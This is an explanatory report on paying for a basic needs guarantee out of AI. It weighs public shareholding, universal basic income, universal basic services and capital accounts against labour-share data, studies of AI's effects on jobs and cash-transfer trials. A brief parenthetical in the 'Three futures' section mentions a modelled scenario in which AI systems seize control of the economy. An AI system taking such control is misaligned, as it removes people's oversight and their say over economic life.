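# Guaranteeing basic needs through publicly owned AI: the proposals, their cost and the politics

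## What a guarantee of basic needs would require, and the proposals on offer

A basic needs guarantee is an enforceable promise that every resident of a country can obtain food, housing, energy, health care, education and care, whether or not they work. Most rich countries already promise parts of that list. The idea of promising all of it, and paying for it out of artificial intelligence (AI), comes from a worry that if software and robots do most paid work, income will flow mainly to whoever owns them. Governments could tax the owners, become owners themselves, or run the machines as a public service. *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of the US Congress, reports that the large AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI have both published policy frameworks in favour of sharing the gains widely.

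### How people meet their needs now

Most working-age adults pay for necessities with their wages. Children, and many of the adults who look after them, live on a relative's wages. The state covers much of the rest through pensions, sickness and unemployment benefits, schools and (in most rich countries) health care. This support also depends on wages, because the state raises much of its money from them.

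In the 38 mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), social security contributions brought in an average of 25.5% of tax revenue in 2023, personal income tax 23.7% and taxes on company profits 11.9%, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025). Personal income tax is largely a tax on wages. Employees' pay supplied at least 60% of it in 24 of the 29 countries for which the OECD (2025) split it by source. In the United States, about three quarters of federal revenue comes from labour, according to *Future tax policy*, an article from the think tank Brookings.

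Economists divide national income into a labour share, which people receive for their work, and a capital share, which goes to the owners of assets such as companies, machines and land. *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (Phillips, 2026) charts the labour share in the US business sector outside farming, which fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026. In the third quarter of 2026 it was 52.7%, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026).

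If the economy grows fast enough, wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026) find that both happen in the main model of *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, which assumes that businesses can obtain as much new capital as they want at the going price. If the capital stock is fixed instead, wages fall along with the labour share.

The damage to the tax base is more mechanical. Bastani and colleagues study Europe, where most governments tax labour at a higher rate than capital. If *s* is the labour share, *t* the tax rate on labour income and *k* the rate on capital income, revenue from the two is *t* × *s* + *k* × (1 − *s*) as a share of the economy's value added. Each percentage point of income that moves from labour to capital therefore lowers revenue by *t* − *k* percentage points of value added. With made-up rates of 40% on labour and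 20% on capital, a ten-point fall in the labour share would lower revenue by two points.

Growth offsets some of the erosion of the tax base, though possibly not enough. In Bastani and colleagues' main scenario for the European Union, automation makes the economy 12% larger, but the budget deficit still rises by nearly one percentage point of value added if tax rates stay the same. This assumes that public services expand as people grow richer and want more of them. If governments instead freeze services in real terms, the deficit falls by 1.5 points. An eroding tax base therefore need not bankrupt governments, but it does make a more generous welfare state, such as one that guarantees basic needs, harder to pay for.

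Korinek and Lockwood (2025), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, think that machines able to do virtually all valuable work might eventually undermine taxes on consumption as well as taxes on labour. A sales tax raises little from an economy that puts most of its output into building more machines.

AI may have caused very little of this so far. The labour share has been falling for decades, which GDN Online, a news site, attributes to weaker unions and the movement of well-paid factory work overseas, and later to automation and possibly AI. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service had found no evidence of widespread disruption to the labour market from AI. Long (2026), in *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, calls the concern about the tax base overstated and advises governments against redesigning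 taxes around it. The OECD's *Financing of Social Protection* (2026) lists shrinking working-age populations, as well as labour-replacing technology, among the pressures on labour income, the main source of funding for social protection in most of its member countries.

### Three futures

How far the labour share could fall depends on what AI becomes able to do. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, explore the possibilities with a simple model of production. Output requires physical capital (buildings and machines, including computer chips and robots) and thinking, which either people or AI can supply. The model is *Y* = *F*(*K*, *G*(*H*, *AI*)), where *Y* is output, *K* physical capital and *H* human thinking. Capital and thinking cannot replace each other, but people and AI may be able to. Whether they can determines who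 gets paid, because when production needs two inputs together, the income goes to the scarcer one.

If AI remains a tool that is useless without a person directing it, human work limits how much can be produced. AI then becomes plentiful and cheap, its share of income shrinks towards zero, and labour keeps a stable share.

Partial automation means that AI can do some necessary tasks alone but not others. People move into the remaining tasks, where their work is scarce and well paid. Growiec and colleagues find that the labour share eventually reaches the level it would have reached with AI as a tool, though the rise in inequality along the way may last longer. This result would be less reassuring in practice, because the model assumes that all displaced workers can move into the remaining tasks, even if that means a driver becoming a nurse, and it doesn't specify how long the transition would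 take.

Full automation is the hypothetical state in which machines can do every economically necessary task without people. The labour share then tends to zero and the capital share to one, and the distribution of income becomes simply the distribution of capital. (Growiec and colleagues also describe futures in which AI systems hold property themselves or seize control of the economy. Redistribution by human governments would matter less and less in the former and not at all in the latter, and the proposals below all presume that people stay in charge.)

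### What the public could own

"Publicly owned AI production" can mean three different things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

A government can own shares in AI companies, which bring dividends and votes at shareholders' meetings, but someone still has to use the dividends to provide food and housing. Britain launched a £500 million fund in 2026 to invest in domestic AI start-ups, and the Chinese state has held stakes in AI firms for over a decade, according to the Congressional Research Service.

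A government can own compute (the chips and data centres on which AI runs) and models (the trained systems). When a public body runs these as a public service, the arrangement is usually called public AI. It would let schools, hospitals and ministries use AI without a private supplier, but it would not itself produce food.

Another option is for a government to own the automated farms, factories and clinics that provide the necessities. This comes closest to a guarantee of basic needs, since these facilities produce the promised goods and services. It would also require the most from the state, which would have to manage production in many industries at once.

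The choice between these depends partly on whether hardware or software earns the income. Growiec and colleagues expect it to go to hardware under full automation, because software can spread quickly to whatever hardware exists and so stops being scarce. A state that owned excellent models but rented its chips would then earn almost nothing from what it owned. But their model leaves out market power, and a company with few rivals could keep charging a high price for software that costs little to copy. Shares in the big technology companies would hedge against either outcome, since these companies also own a great deal of hardware.

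### The proposals and the control they give

Universal basic income (UBI) is a regular cash payment to every individual. The Basic Income Earth Network's *About basic income*, the standard reference, lists five features: the payment is periodic, in cash, individual, universal and unconditional, so that nobody has to pass a means test or look for work. Universal basic services (UBS) supply the necessities themselves, free or nearly free. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, suggest picturing a Nordic welfare state that also provides food and housing. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, in their usage AI and robotics that could take over many people's jobs.)

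The other two proposals concern assets. Under universal basic capital (UBC), the government gives each citizen income-earning assets in their own name, such as shares in AI companies or in a fund that tracks the whole stock market, usually with limits on selling them. These limits are essential because many people would otherwise sell, and ownership would concentrate again. A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of financial assets that a state owns and manages for public purposes. Alaska's fund pays residents a cash dividend and Norway's helps pay for public services, so this kind of fund can support either cash or UBS.

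Trammell and Ho, of the research organisation Epoch AI, rank UBI, a sovereign wealth fund and UBC by how much control over capital each gives to citizens. UBI gives the least of these three, because citizens can only vote for politicians, who can tax and regulate companies. A sovereign wealth fund gives somewhat more, because the state can also act as a shareholder and keeps its claim on dividends if the company moves abroad. UBC gives the most, because citizens vote their own shares and collect their own dividends without the state in between. Trammell and Ho add two extremes to the scale: voluntary giving by the rich, which gives citizens no control, and UBC with "kill switches", devices that let each citizen shut down or even destroy a particular piece of equipment. They admit that this last option sounds cartoonish.

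UBS belongs to the older argument over whether to give people money or goods, so it does not fit on this scale. Trammell and Ho also warn that control has several dimensions. A democratic government that votes a large block of shares aggressively might give citizens more say over companies than millions of small shareholders who never attend a meeting.

An alternative is to pay people cash and let them buy shares if they want control. Trammell and Ho see some merit in this but offer three replies. First, people used to living on wages may save too little. Second, concentrated ownership may give the richest undue political influence, which harms everyone and which no individual can fix by buying shares. Third, a large fund can invest more cheaply than a small saver and can buy into private companies that are closed to small savers.

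The proposals also assume different degrees of automation. A small UBI could work at any level, but a UBI that replaces wages presupposes full or nearly full automation. UBS can begin while AI is only a tool, since the Nordic countries already provide much of it, but the version in which public machines make necessities almost free needs at least partial automation in the relevant industries. A sovereign wealth fund or UBC pays out in proportion to the income from capital, so either one would supplement wages under partial automation and be nearly the only income most people would have under full automation.

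### What would count as a guarantee

None of these proposals is a guarantee merely by virtue of its name. Four tests separate a guarantee from a benefit.

What people receive must be enough to cover the whole list of needs at the prices they face. The five features of UBI do not include an amount, so a payment of one dollar a month to everyone would qualify as a UBI. Coverage must also be universal. A basic needs guarantee covers residents, but advocates of UBC and of dividends from public funds usually speak of citizens, which could exclude migrant workers.

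The guarantee must be legally enforceable, so that someone who goes without food, housing or medical treatment can get it through a court or tribunal. A dividend that a fund's managers may cut in a bad year does not meet this requirement, however generous it usually is.

Finally, the guarantee must last through recessions and changes of government, and keep up with the economy. Growiec and colleagues point out that a fixed cash sum would soon become irrelevant in a fast-growing economy, and that owners of capital would have reason to lobby for a UBI that grows more slowly than their own income. UBC avoids this problem because its value rises with the capital stock, but it can also fall with the stock market. The Congressional Research Service described US share valuations in August 2026 as historically high, and noted that investment booms in new technologies have often ended in a crash.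 A crash would immediately hurt households that depended on AI shares to pay their rent.

### Four positions and what divides them

Those who would keep AI production private expect competition to make necessities cheap and most people to go on earning, with the existing welfare state supporting those who cannot. A second group would also keep ownership private, but would tax AI profits and pay everyone a universal basic income (UBI). Supporters of public shareholding want the state or its citizens to own part of the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, for example, would move half the equity of certain AI companies into a federal fund. Supporters of state-run AI want public bodies to operate the technology and provide what it produces as universal basic services (UBS).

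The disagreement is partly about values, but much of it is about facts. One question is which needs AI can make cheaper to meet. If housing and care stay scarce, extra cash may only raise their prices, which favours providing them directly. Another is whether there will be enough money, which depends especially on the size of AI rents, the income from AI beyond what its producers need to keep producing. The case for public ownership also depends on whether governments can own or run companies without ruining them. The political questions are which systems would adopt any of these proposals and whether governments would keep paying once they need few workers. Doubt about continued payment is the main reason Trammell and Ho give for caring who controls the capital.

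Most countries have no large AI company to tax or own. When Bastani and colleagues let foreign investors supply all the new capital in their European model, government budgets worsened even with public services frozen. This happened because the income that went abroad was not subject to the consumption tax or, where countries tax investors based on where they live, to the capital tax.

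## The case for keeping AI production private

Most people who oppose both public shares in AI companies and a universal payment agree that AI could make a country much richer. They expect competition, wages and existing welfare to spread the gains. They think a government that takes over part of the industry in advance gives up growth to solve a problem that may never arise.

### Competition and prices

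In a hypothetical example, an accounting firm charges $200 for a tax return that costs $180 to prepare, mostly in wages. AI then cuts the cost to $50. The first firm to use it makes $150 on each return, until a rival buys similar software and charges $150 to win its customers. Another rival charges $100. The price keeps falling until it covers only the cost and a normal profit. By then customers have nearly all of the saving, and few AI rents remain for a government to tax or own. The prices of cloth and artificial light fell in much the same way.

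The argument depends on rivals being able to catch up. Kapoor and Narayanan wrote in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that the core techniques for building AI are well known and that adversaries, especially states, can match the best systems within months. They were arguing that governments cannot keep dangerous models from spreading, but if rivals can match a model that quickly, its maker also cannot charge a premium for long.

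Free-market critics think public ownership would weaken this competition. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* attacks Senator Sanders's bill for a federal fund of AI shares. The think tank expects the AI companies' suppliers to worry less about having the best product than about "who has the best relationship with the White House". It also objects to one shareholder owning half of each competing company. Federal law generally stops one person from serving as a director of two competitors, because the companies might then coordinate. Under the bill, government representatives with the same instructions would sit on all the boards. The bill forbids them to coordinate the companies' competitive conduct, but American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce that ban.

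The Competitive Enterprise Institute, a libertarian think tank, opposes both UBI and public shareholding. The institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* contrasts wealth from "competitive enterprise and voluntary exchange" with wealth handed out jointly by politicians and favoured companies, which it thinks makes people dependent. The institute finds it remarkable that anyone would propose a bigger government because AI "may create too much" prosperity. It is also suspicious of the AI companies, since OpenAI has published a blueprint that includes public wealth funds and wage supports.

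David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI "czar", blames AI executives for frightening the public with forecasts of job losses, and wrote that he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). His serious objection is to what he calls "corporate-government fusion". He argues that a government that controlled AI could use it to watch people, shape what they read and make benefits conditional on approved behaviour. That would matter a great deal to someone who relied on the same government for food and housing. His argument is stronger against state-run AI than against a passive shareholding, though, and governments can already attach conditions to ordinary welfare.

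### An investor who expects to lose half

Fear of expropriation can reduce investment even if the government never takes anything. Suppose an investor can spend $100 million on a data centre that will earn $12 million a year after all costs, a 12% return. Equally risky projects elsewhere return 8%, so she builds it. If she expects the government to take half the earnings, her expected return falls to 6% and she invests elsewhere. The data centre would have to earn 16% before the government's share to match the 8% she could get elsewhere.

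If other projects return *h* and an investor expects to lose a fraction *q* of her earnings from an AI project, she needs that project to return at least *h* / (1 − *q*). If other projects return 8%, and a bill that would take half her earnings has a one-in-four chance of passing, her expected loss is one eighth and she needs a return of about 9.1%. The possibility that the bill will pass can therefore stop some projects.

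Taking half of a company's shares can cost investors much more than taxing half of their profit. American Action Forum explains that under the Sanders bill, a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100 and give them to the Treasury, leaving the original owners with half the company. Suppose an investor put in $100 million and planned to sell her stake a year later for $112 million. A 50% tax on her profit would leave her with $106 million, but losing half her stake would leave her with $56 million. The bill would also apply to shares that companies issue later, so it would affect new investment as well as old.

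The sums at risk are large. The Congressional Research Service cites projections that AI-related investment in 2026 will exceed $1 trillion worldwide and come close to $600 billion in the United States. But American Action Forum does not estimate how much of this the bill would deter, and the argument fails for projects with high enough returns. A data centre that earned 20% would still return 10% to the investor after the government took half, so she would still build it. The larger the rents from AI, the more a government can take without stopping investment. The argument also does not apply to a government that pays for its share. If the state covers half the construction cost in exchange for half the earnings, the investor still makes 12% on her own money.

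Some AI executives do not seem to think a public stake would scare investors away. Ma reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed to President Trump in early 2025 that the government acquire shares, and that later talks centred on companies handing over shares voluntarily. This would not reassure American Action Forum, which expects companies with a government shareholder to seek rules that keep out new competitors and preferential access to public contracts.

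### Why mass joblessness may be far off

The case for private ownership is much stronger if most people will still have jobs in twenty years. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) give a reason to expect this in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think how fast people and organisations change will limit its effects on society more than its capabilities will. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years.

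Kapoor and Narayanan point out that before a new capability affects the economy, someone has to build a product around it, companies have to reorganise their work and everyone has to deal with regulation. The idea goes back to their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, so the word does not mean unimportant.

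Jobs can also change without disappearing. In *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026*, Lichtenberg (2026) reports that Narayanan compares work to a sandwich in which the meat (the core task) shrinks while the bun (checking and supervising) grows. Lichtenberg also quotes the political writer Richard Hanania, who lists less noble reasons for managers to keep staff whom AI could replace, such as having "someone to share blame with if things go wrong".

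Forecasts of mass displacement often leave all of this out. *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* (2025), a report by the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff, estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs within ten years. The staff got this figure by asking ChatGPT to go through federal job descriptions and predict which tasks machines could perform. At best, the figure measures what machines could do, and it gives little indication of how soon employers would use them.

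Slow diffusion of AI is compatible with any kind of ownership, but it helps the case for private production because it gives governments time to see what happens before they act. The prediction that diffusion will be slow is less secure than it looks, because the obstacles Kapoor and colleagues describe are human ones, and a new company that uses AI from the start has no old workflow to reorganise.

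### What the labour market shows so far

American employers are not laying off an unusually high number of people. Lichtenberg reports that in September 2026 they laid off 1% of their workers and hired new workers equal to 3.4% of their workforce. In early November, the four-week average of new unemployment claims was 195,000, the lowest on record.

The weakness in white-collar employment is in hiring. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) summarises a November 2026 report on office careers by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies job data, and RAISE US, a group that helps workers adapt to AI. The researchers calculated that the country would have about 33.4 million white-collar jobs if employment had stayed on its 2005–2019 growth path, but it has about 31.9 million. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4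 million jobs. The missing workers, they write, are "not being hired in the first place".

This comparison shows how far hiring has fallen behind an old trend, but it doesn't identify the cause. The researchers mention higher interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree as other possible causes. Their data on job advertisements relate more directly to AI. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of postings was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while it barely changed across the wider economy. Even so, companies that adopt AI may differ from others in ways that also affect whom they hire.

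The best-known evidence that AI is involved comes from payroll records covering millions of US workers up to June 2026. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in the August revision of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, find no widespread displacement. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. Experienced workers show no comparable gap. The November 2025 version put the relative decline for young workers at 16%.

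AI is a plausible cause because the losses are mainly in occupations where people use AI to replace tasks rather than assist with them, and because the gap remains when the researchers exclude technology companies or allow for rising interest rates. But the gap shrinks when they account for education, and some of the trends began before generative AI. The researchers describe their results as early indicators, not estimates of what AI caused.

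Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether the same thing had happened before. Using government data up to the end of 2025, they measured how much employment in exposed industries had changed relative to other industries among 22- to 24-year-olds, then subtracted the same figure for 35- to 44-year-olds. By this measure, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16%. The same calculation gives a fall of about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath and about 18% for the 2008–09 recession, both before generative AI existed.

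A pattern that recurs in recessions is weak evidence that a new technology is the cause. But the United States has not been in a recession during the recent drop, and Meng and Chen find that the drop is larger than in most periods without a recession. Older workers in exposed industries also lost jobs in the earlier episodes, which does not appear to be happening now. Meng and Chen conclude that they cannot attribute the decline to AI, but they do not rule it out.

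*Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) reviews a study by Iscenko and Millet, which found that junior and senior job postings in occupations highly exposed to AI have fallen roughly in parallel since spring 2022. The decline began months before ChatGPT came out, which makes it harder to attribute to AI. If AI were mainly replacing beginners, junior postings should also have fallen further than senior ones.

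New graduates in 2026 were perhaps the first to look for work after AI had become common in offices. In *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, Fairlie and Wu (2026) compared unemployment among these graduates from June to August with unemployment among new graduates in the previous four summers, older graduates, and young people without degrees. They found no significant rise, even when they included graduates who wanted a job but had not been looking. However, a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but works in a café counts as employed in these figures.

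AI could also be holding down pay. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), written for the investment firm Apollo, compares 321 occupations using records of how people use Anthropic's Claude. Since 2023, real wage growth has declined by 6.7% in the occupations most exposed to AI, with the worst effects among the lowest paid and no detectable loss of jobs. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found nearly the reverse, that employment had adjusted but base pay had not. Because these studies of the same labour market disagree on something as basic as whether AI is affecting pay or jobs, neither result should carry much weight in policy yet.

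### Helping the people who lose out

There is no mass unemployment for a universal payment to relieve, though young office workers may well need help. Supporters of targeted welfare think this favours their approach. If five million of a country's 100 million adults lost their jobs for good, paying each of them $20,000 a year would cost $100 billion annually, while paying every adult that amount would cost $2 trillion. A targeted system can count as a basic needs guarantee if it reaches everyone who would otherwise go without, but means tests often miss people who qualify. Full automation would also eliminate the saving, because nearly everyone would need the payment.

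For many people the more pressing need may be a route into another job. *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. It also estimates that about 11 million workers may have to change occupation, and that only about one in seven of them could do so with little or no retraining. RAISE US is testing support programmes in Arkansas, Connecticut, Maryland and Utah. *Raimondo launches AI project with backing of tech giants* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that its donors have given more than $500 million. Its backers include Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation, which have an obvious interest in seeing milder remedies than expropriation succeed.

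Some people outside the free-market camp also have doubts about cash payments. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argues that full employment should come first. He would spend revenue from AI-driven productivity gains on new jobs in care, education and public services.

### Replies from the other camps

Competition may be weaker than defenders of private ownership assume. The Congressional Research Service counts eight technology companies with large AI activities, among them Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet, that together make up more than 40% of the value of the S&P 500 index of large US companies. That share reflects what investors expect, and the companies do compete with one another, but investors would hardly value them so highly if they expected competition to wipe out the profits. If models are easy to copy but the most advanced chips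 remain scarce, AI services could be cheap while whoever makes or owns the chips still earns large AI rents. Defenders of private ownership can answer that the remedy for monopoly is antitrust law, which breaks up market power without making the government a shareholder.

A second reply is that the public helped make AI possible. Governments and universities paid for decades of research before AI made money, and companies trained their models on text and images that millions of people produced. Some of those people are now suing. In *Big AI to humanity*, Butterick (2026), who represents the plaintiffs in eight of the cases, counts 142 US copyright cases over generative AI. These contributions make it harder to argue that the profits belong to the companies alone, but they do not settle what the public should receive. The plaintiffs are suing over their own works, and taxpayers also funded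 much of the research behind the internet without getting shares in the companies that used it.

The most damaging reply concerns timing. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs economists expect about another year of calm before AI displaces more people, and that one of them estimates up to 9% of US workers could eventually lose their jobs in the transition. Routine jobs such as clerical work disappeared in steps during the recessions of the early 1980s, 2001, 2008 and 2020, and did not come back. If AI follows the same pattern, a government that waits for proof of displacement will get it in the middle of a recession, when tax revenue is falling and millions of people need help at once.

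Waiting could bring about the expropriation that investors fear. If investors suspect that mass unemployment would force a government to seize AI companies, a promise to leave the companies alone will not reassure them. A moderate levy whose terms they know before they build might deter less investment than the threat of one imposed later in desperation. Supporters of private ownership could respond by passing laws now that automatically raise unemployment benefits and retraining budgets when employment falls below a set level. That would remove much of the danger of delay, but the government would still have to fund the increases from a tax base that depends mainly on wages.

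## The case for taxing AI profits and paying everyone cash

Supporters of a UBI mostly agree with the free-market camp that private companies should own and run AI, but they would tax the profits and share the money equally among everyone in cash.

### Why cash, and why everyone

A tenant behind on her rent and a homeowner with a broken boiler need different things, and each knows what they need better than an official does. Cash lets each of them deal with their own problem. Weeks, in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk want to design your safety net* (2026), makes the same point against proposals to give citizens a stake in computing power, arguing that nobody can pay rent with compute. She adds that people can also spend cash on politics, including campaigns against the companies whose taxes paid for it.

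Targeted welfare requires officials to identify who needs help, which may be unusually hard when AI is the cause. American white-collar employment has weakened mainly because of reduced hiring, so many of the people affected were never hired in the first place. A 23-year-old who would have become a junior analyst a few years ago has no redundancy letter as evidence. She usually cannot claim unemployment insurance either, because it requires a record of past earnings. A UBI would reach her without anyone having to prove that AI caused her unemployment.

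Means tests also reduce the reward for working. If a benefit falls by 60 cents for every extra dollar earned, someone who takes a job paying $1,000 a month gains only $400. With a UBI, she would keep the full $1,000, less ordinary tax. A UBI needs a much larger budget, but the gross figure overstates the net cost. A rich person who receives $20,000 and pays $30,000 more in tax, for example, ends up $10,000 worse off.

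The government would also have little to manage under this plan. Tax offices already exist, and a government that only collects tax has no reason to put representatives on the boards of competing companies. However, a high enough tax on AI profits could deter investment in a new data centre, just as a public stake could.

### Freedom without a job

The Belgian philosopher Philippe Van Parijs gave the best-known philosophical defence of basic income in *Real Freedom for All* (1995). He distinguishes formal freedom, which a person has if nobody stops her from doing something, from real freedom, which also requires the means to do it. Someone with no savings is formally free to leave a bad job, but she has little real freedom to do so if she would then be unable to eat.

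Van Parijs thinks a just society gives as much real freedom as possible to those who have the least of it. He concludes that it should pay the highest basic income the economy can sustain, with no obligation to work. A work requirement would favour people who happen to like paid jobs over people who would rather do something else. He would put extra support for disabled people ahead of the basic income, since equal cash does little for someone who has to spend most of it on care.

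Many people think paying everyone cash is unfair to workers, because others would have to support people who can work but choose not to. John Rawls, whose theory of justice Van Parijs builds on, thought that people who spend all day surfing off Malibu have no claim on public funds.

Van Parijs answers that workers do not earn all of their income through effort. Some of it comes from natural resources and inherited technology, and some from the luck of getting a good job. When good jobs are scarce, anyone who holds one has taken something other people also wanted and owes them compensation. The surfer has a claim too, because he has left his share of the jobs to somebody else.

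This reply is not very convincing when most people who want a job can find one. It becomes more convincing as jobs become scarcer. Under full automation the original objection no longer applies, because the surfer has no workers to live off, and the dispute is then about what the owners of machines owe everyone else.

### Supporters who build AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, supports UBI conditionally. His essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) first proposes better data on job displacement and incentives to keep people in work, such as wage insurance for those who have to take a lower-paying job. He expects much of the workforce to need long-term income support only if AI permanently reduces the demand for labour on a large scale. He suggests taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a UBI, but he names no amount. He mentions capital accounts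 for everyone as an alternative.

Amodei thinks this is affordable because AI may change the usual trade-off between growth and equality. Governments hesitate to tax heavily because growth is fragile. If AI makes growth very fast and inequality extreme, losing a little growth matters less than sharing the proceeds. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had also made a $200 million commitment, with few details. That amount is less than a dollar per American.

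Elon Musk, whose companies build both AI and robots, wrote in April that "Universal HIGH INCOME" through federal cheques was the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI (The Washington Times, 2026). He added that it would not cause inflation, because output would grow much faster than the money supply. If the money supply rises by 20% and output by 50%, for example, prices should fall on average.

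Widerquist, in *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income* (2026), calls this possible but naive. Robots could make clothes almost free while rents in big cities kept rising, and an average would hide the difference. The cheques might also arrive years before the goods. A government that paid for the cheques with taxes would largely avoid the problem, because it would move existing money rather than create more, but Musk does not mention a tax in his post.

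### What people did with the money

Researchers have studied unconditional payments in rich and poor countries. The main cases differ greatly in whom they paid and for how long.

| Place and period | Recipients | Payment | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois and Texas, 2020–2023 | 1,000 people aged 21 to 40 on low incomes | $1,000 a month | 3 years |
| Germany, 2021–2024 | 122 people aged 21 to 40 who lived alone, on low to middle incomes | €1,200 a month | 3 years |
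| Finland, 2017–2018 | 2,000 unemployed people aged 25 to 58 | €560 a month | 2 years |
| Rural Kenya, from 2018 | More than 20,000 people in 195 villages | About $0.75 a day per adult, or a lump sum | 2 or 12 years for the regular payments |
| Alaska, since 1982 | Nearly all residents | Varies; $1,606 in 2019 | Permanent |

The experiment in Illinois and Texas is the most informative about how cash payments affect work. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) compared the recipients with 2,000 similar people who received only $50 a month. The larger payment raised household income by about 40%. According to the September 2025 revision, it reduced labour market participation by 3.9 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients' partners cut their hours by about as much. For every $100 a household received, its other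 income fell by $29.

Recipients mostly used the extra time for leisure. They did not spend noticeably more time on childcare or looking for work, and they did not end up in better jobs. They became more interested in starting a business but were no more likely to start one. Van Parijs would presumably count freely chosen leisure as a success, but it also reduced tax revenue.

But Sarah Miller, a member of the research team, mentions in *New Research* some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important than the comparison group did.

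Recipients spent the money largely on necessities. University of Chicago Urban Labs reports that they spent at least $310 a month more than the comparison group, with the biggest increases in food, rent and transport. Their savings accounts grew by $1,000 to $2,300 during the study, but Vivalt and colleagues find that recipients saved little of the money once other changes in their finances are included.

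*Studies look at health, employment impacts of guaranteed income programs* (Karoub, 2024) reports that the payments did not seem to make people healthier. Stress, mental distress and food insecurity fell in the first year, but OpenResearch, which ran the study, told Futurism that these gains faded in the second and third. OpenResearch describes a recipient, Jeremiah, whose long-standing illnesses made it hard to keep a job. The cash helped him pay his bills, but he still lacked comprehensive health insurance and paid sick leave. In a country without universal health care, $1,000 a month does not buy these, which weakens the claim that cash can guarantee every basic need.

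The German results, published in 2025, were more encouraging. Recipients kept working about 40 hours a week, much like a comparison group of 1,580 people. They also saved more, changed jobs more often, and reported better mental health and greater life satisfaction. But the study had only 122 recipients, so the researchers could easily have missed a fall in working time as small as the American one.

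Weeks reports that the payment in Finland did not significantly change employment but made people more satisfied and less stressed. Finland's official evaluation did find that recipients worked about six extra days each in the second year. The government tightened the rules for ordinary unemployment benefit that same year, so it is hard to tell how much of the extra work came from the basic income. Unlike ordinary benefits, the Finnish payment continued when someone found a job. If that was a strong incentive to work, employment should have risen more.

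The charity GiveDirectly ran the Kenyan programme, the only one of these experiments to include payments lasting more than a few years. *Universal Basic Income: Short-Term Results from a Long-Term Experiment in Kenya* (Banerjee, Faye and colleagues, 2023) found that after two years people worked about as much as before, but many had moved from wage jobs to their own businesses. Lump sums and the promise of 12 years of payments did more for new businesses than two years of monthly payments. Earlier research by much of the same team found less hunger and illness among recipients during the COVID-19 pandemic. Cash can therefore create work in villages that lack capital, but it is less clear that it would in a rich country where people can already borrow and AI is taking over the jobs.

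Alaska comes closest to a real UBI, since its oil-funded dividend is permanent and goes to almost everyone. Jones and Marinescu (2018), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared the state with a weighted mix of other states that had followed a similar path before the dividend began. They found no effect on overall employment, but the share of people in part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. Overall employment may have held steady because Alaskans spent their dividends locally, creating enough jobs in shops and restaurants to offset the people who chose to work less. An experiment that pays a thousand people scattered over two states cannot detect such job creation. But a dividend of $1,606 a year is far too little to live on, so the study cannot show how many Alaskans would work if they had no financial need to.

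Advocates and sceptics can both find support in the smaller American trials. Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviews more than 40 programmes and concludes that cash strengthens employment, partly because full-time work increased substantially in nearly 60% of them. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, finds that cash raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points across 30 randomised trials. In the four largest, which had over half of all the recipients, it lowered employment by an average of 3.2 points.

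The large trials deserve more weight. Half of the 30 trials paid 151 people or fewer, and on average 37% of participants dropped out. If people whose lives are going well are more likely to keep answering surveys, such high dropout will make the results look too good. Still, a loss of 3.2 points is much too small to be a mass exodus from work.

### What the experiments leave out

People's response to a three-year payment is a poor guide to how they would respond to a permanent one. Someone who gives up a career for $1,000 a month has to find another job when the payments end after three years, so recipients may be more cautious about quitting than they would be with a lifelong UBI.

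The recipients in Illinois and Texas were also too few to affect prices or wages. A landlord has no reason to raise rents across a building if one tenant in a thousand gets an extra $1,000 a month, but he may if every tenant gets it. Employers might have to pay more for unpleasant work once nobody needed it to survive, and more people could choose not to work, because it is easier to stop when one's friends have stopped. Kenya's programme paid whole villages, so its results include some of these effects, but in a very different economy.

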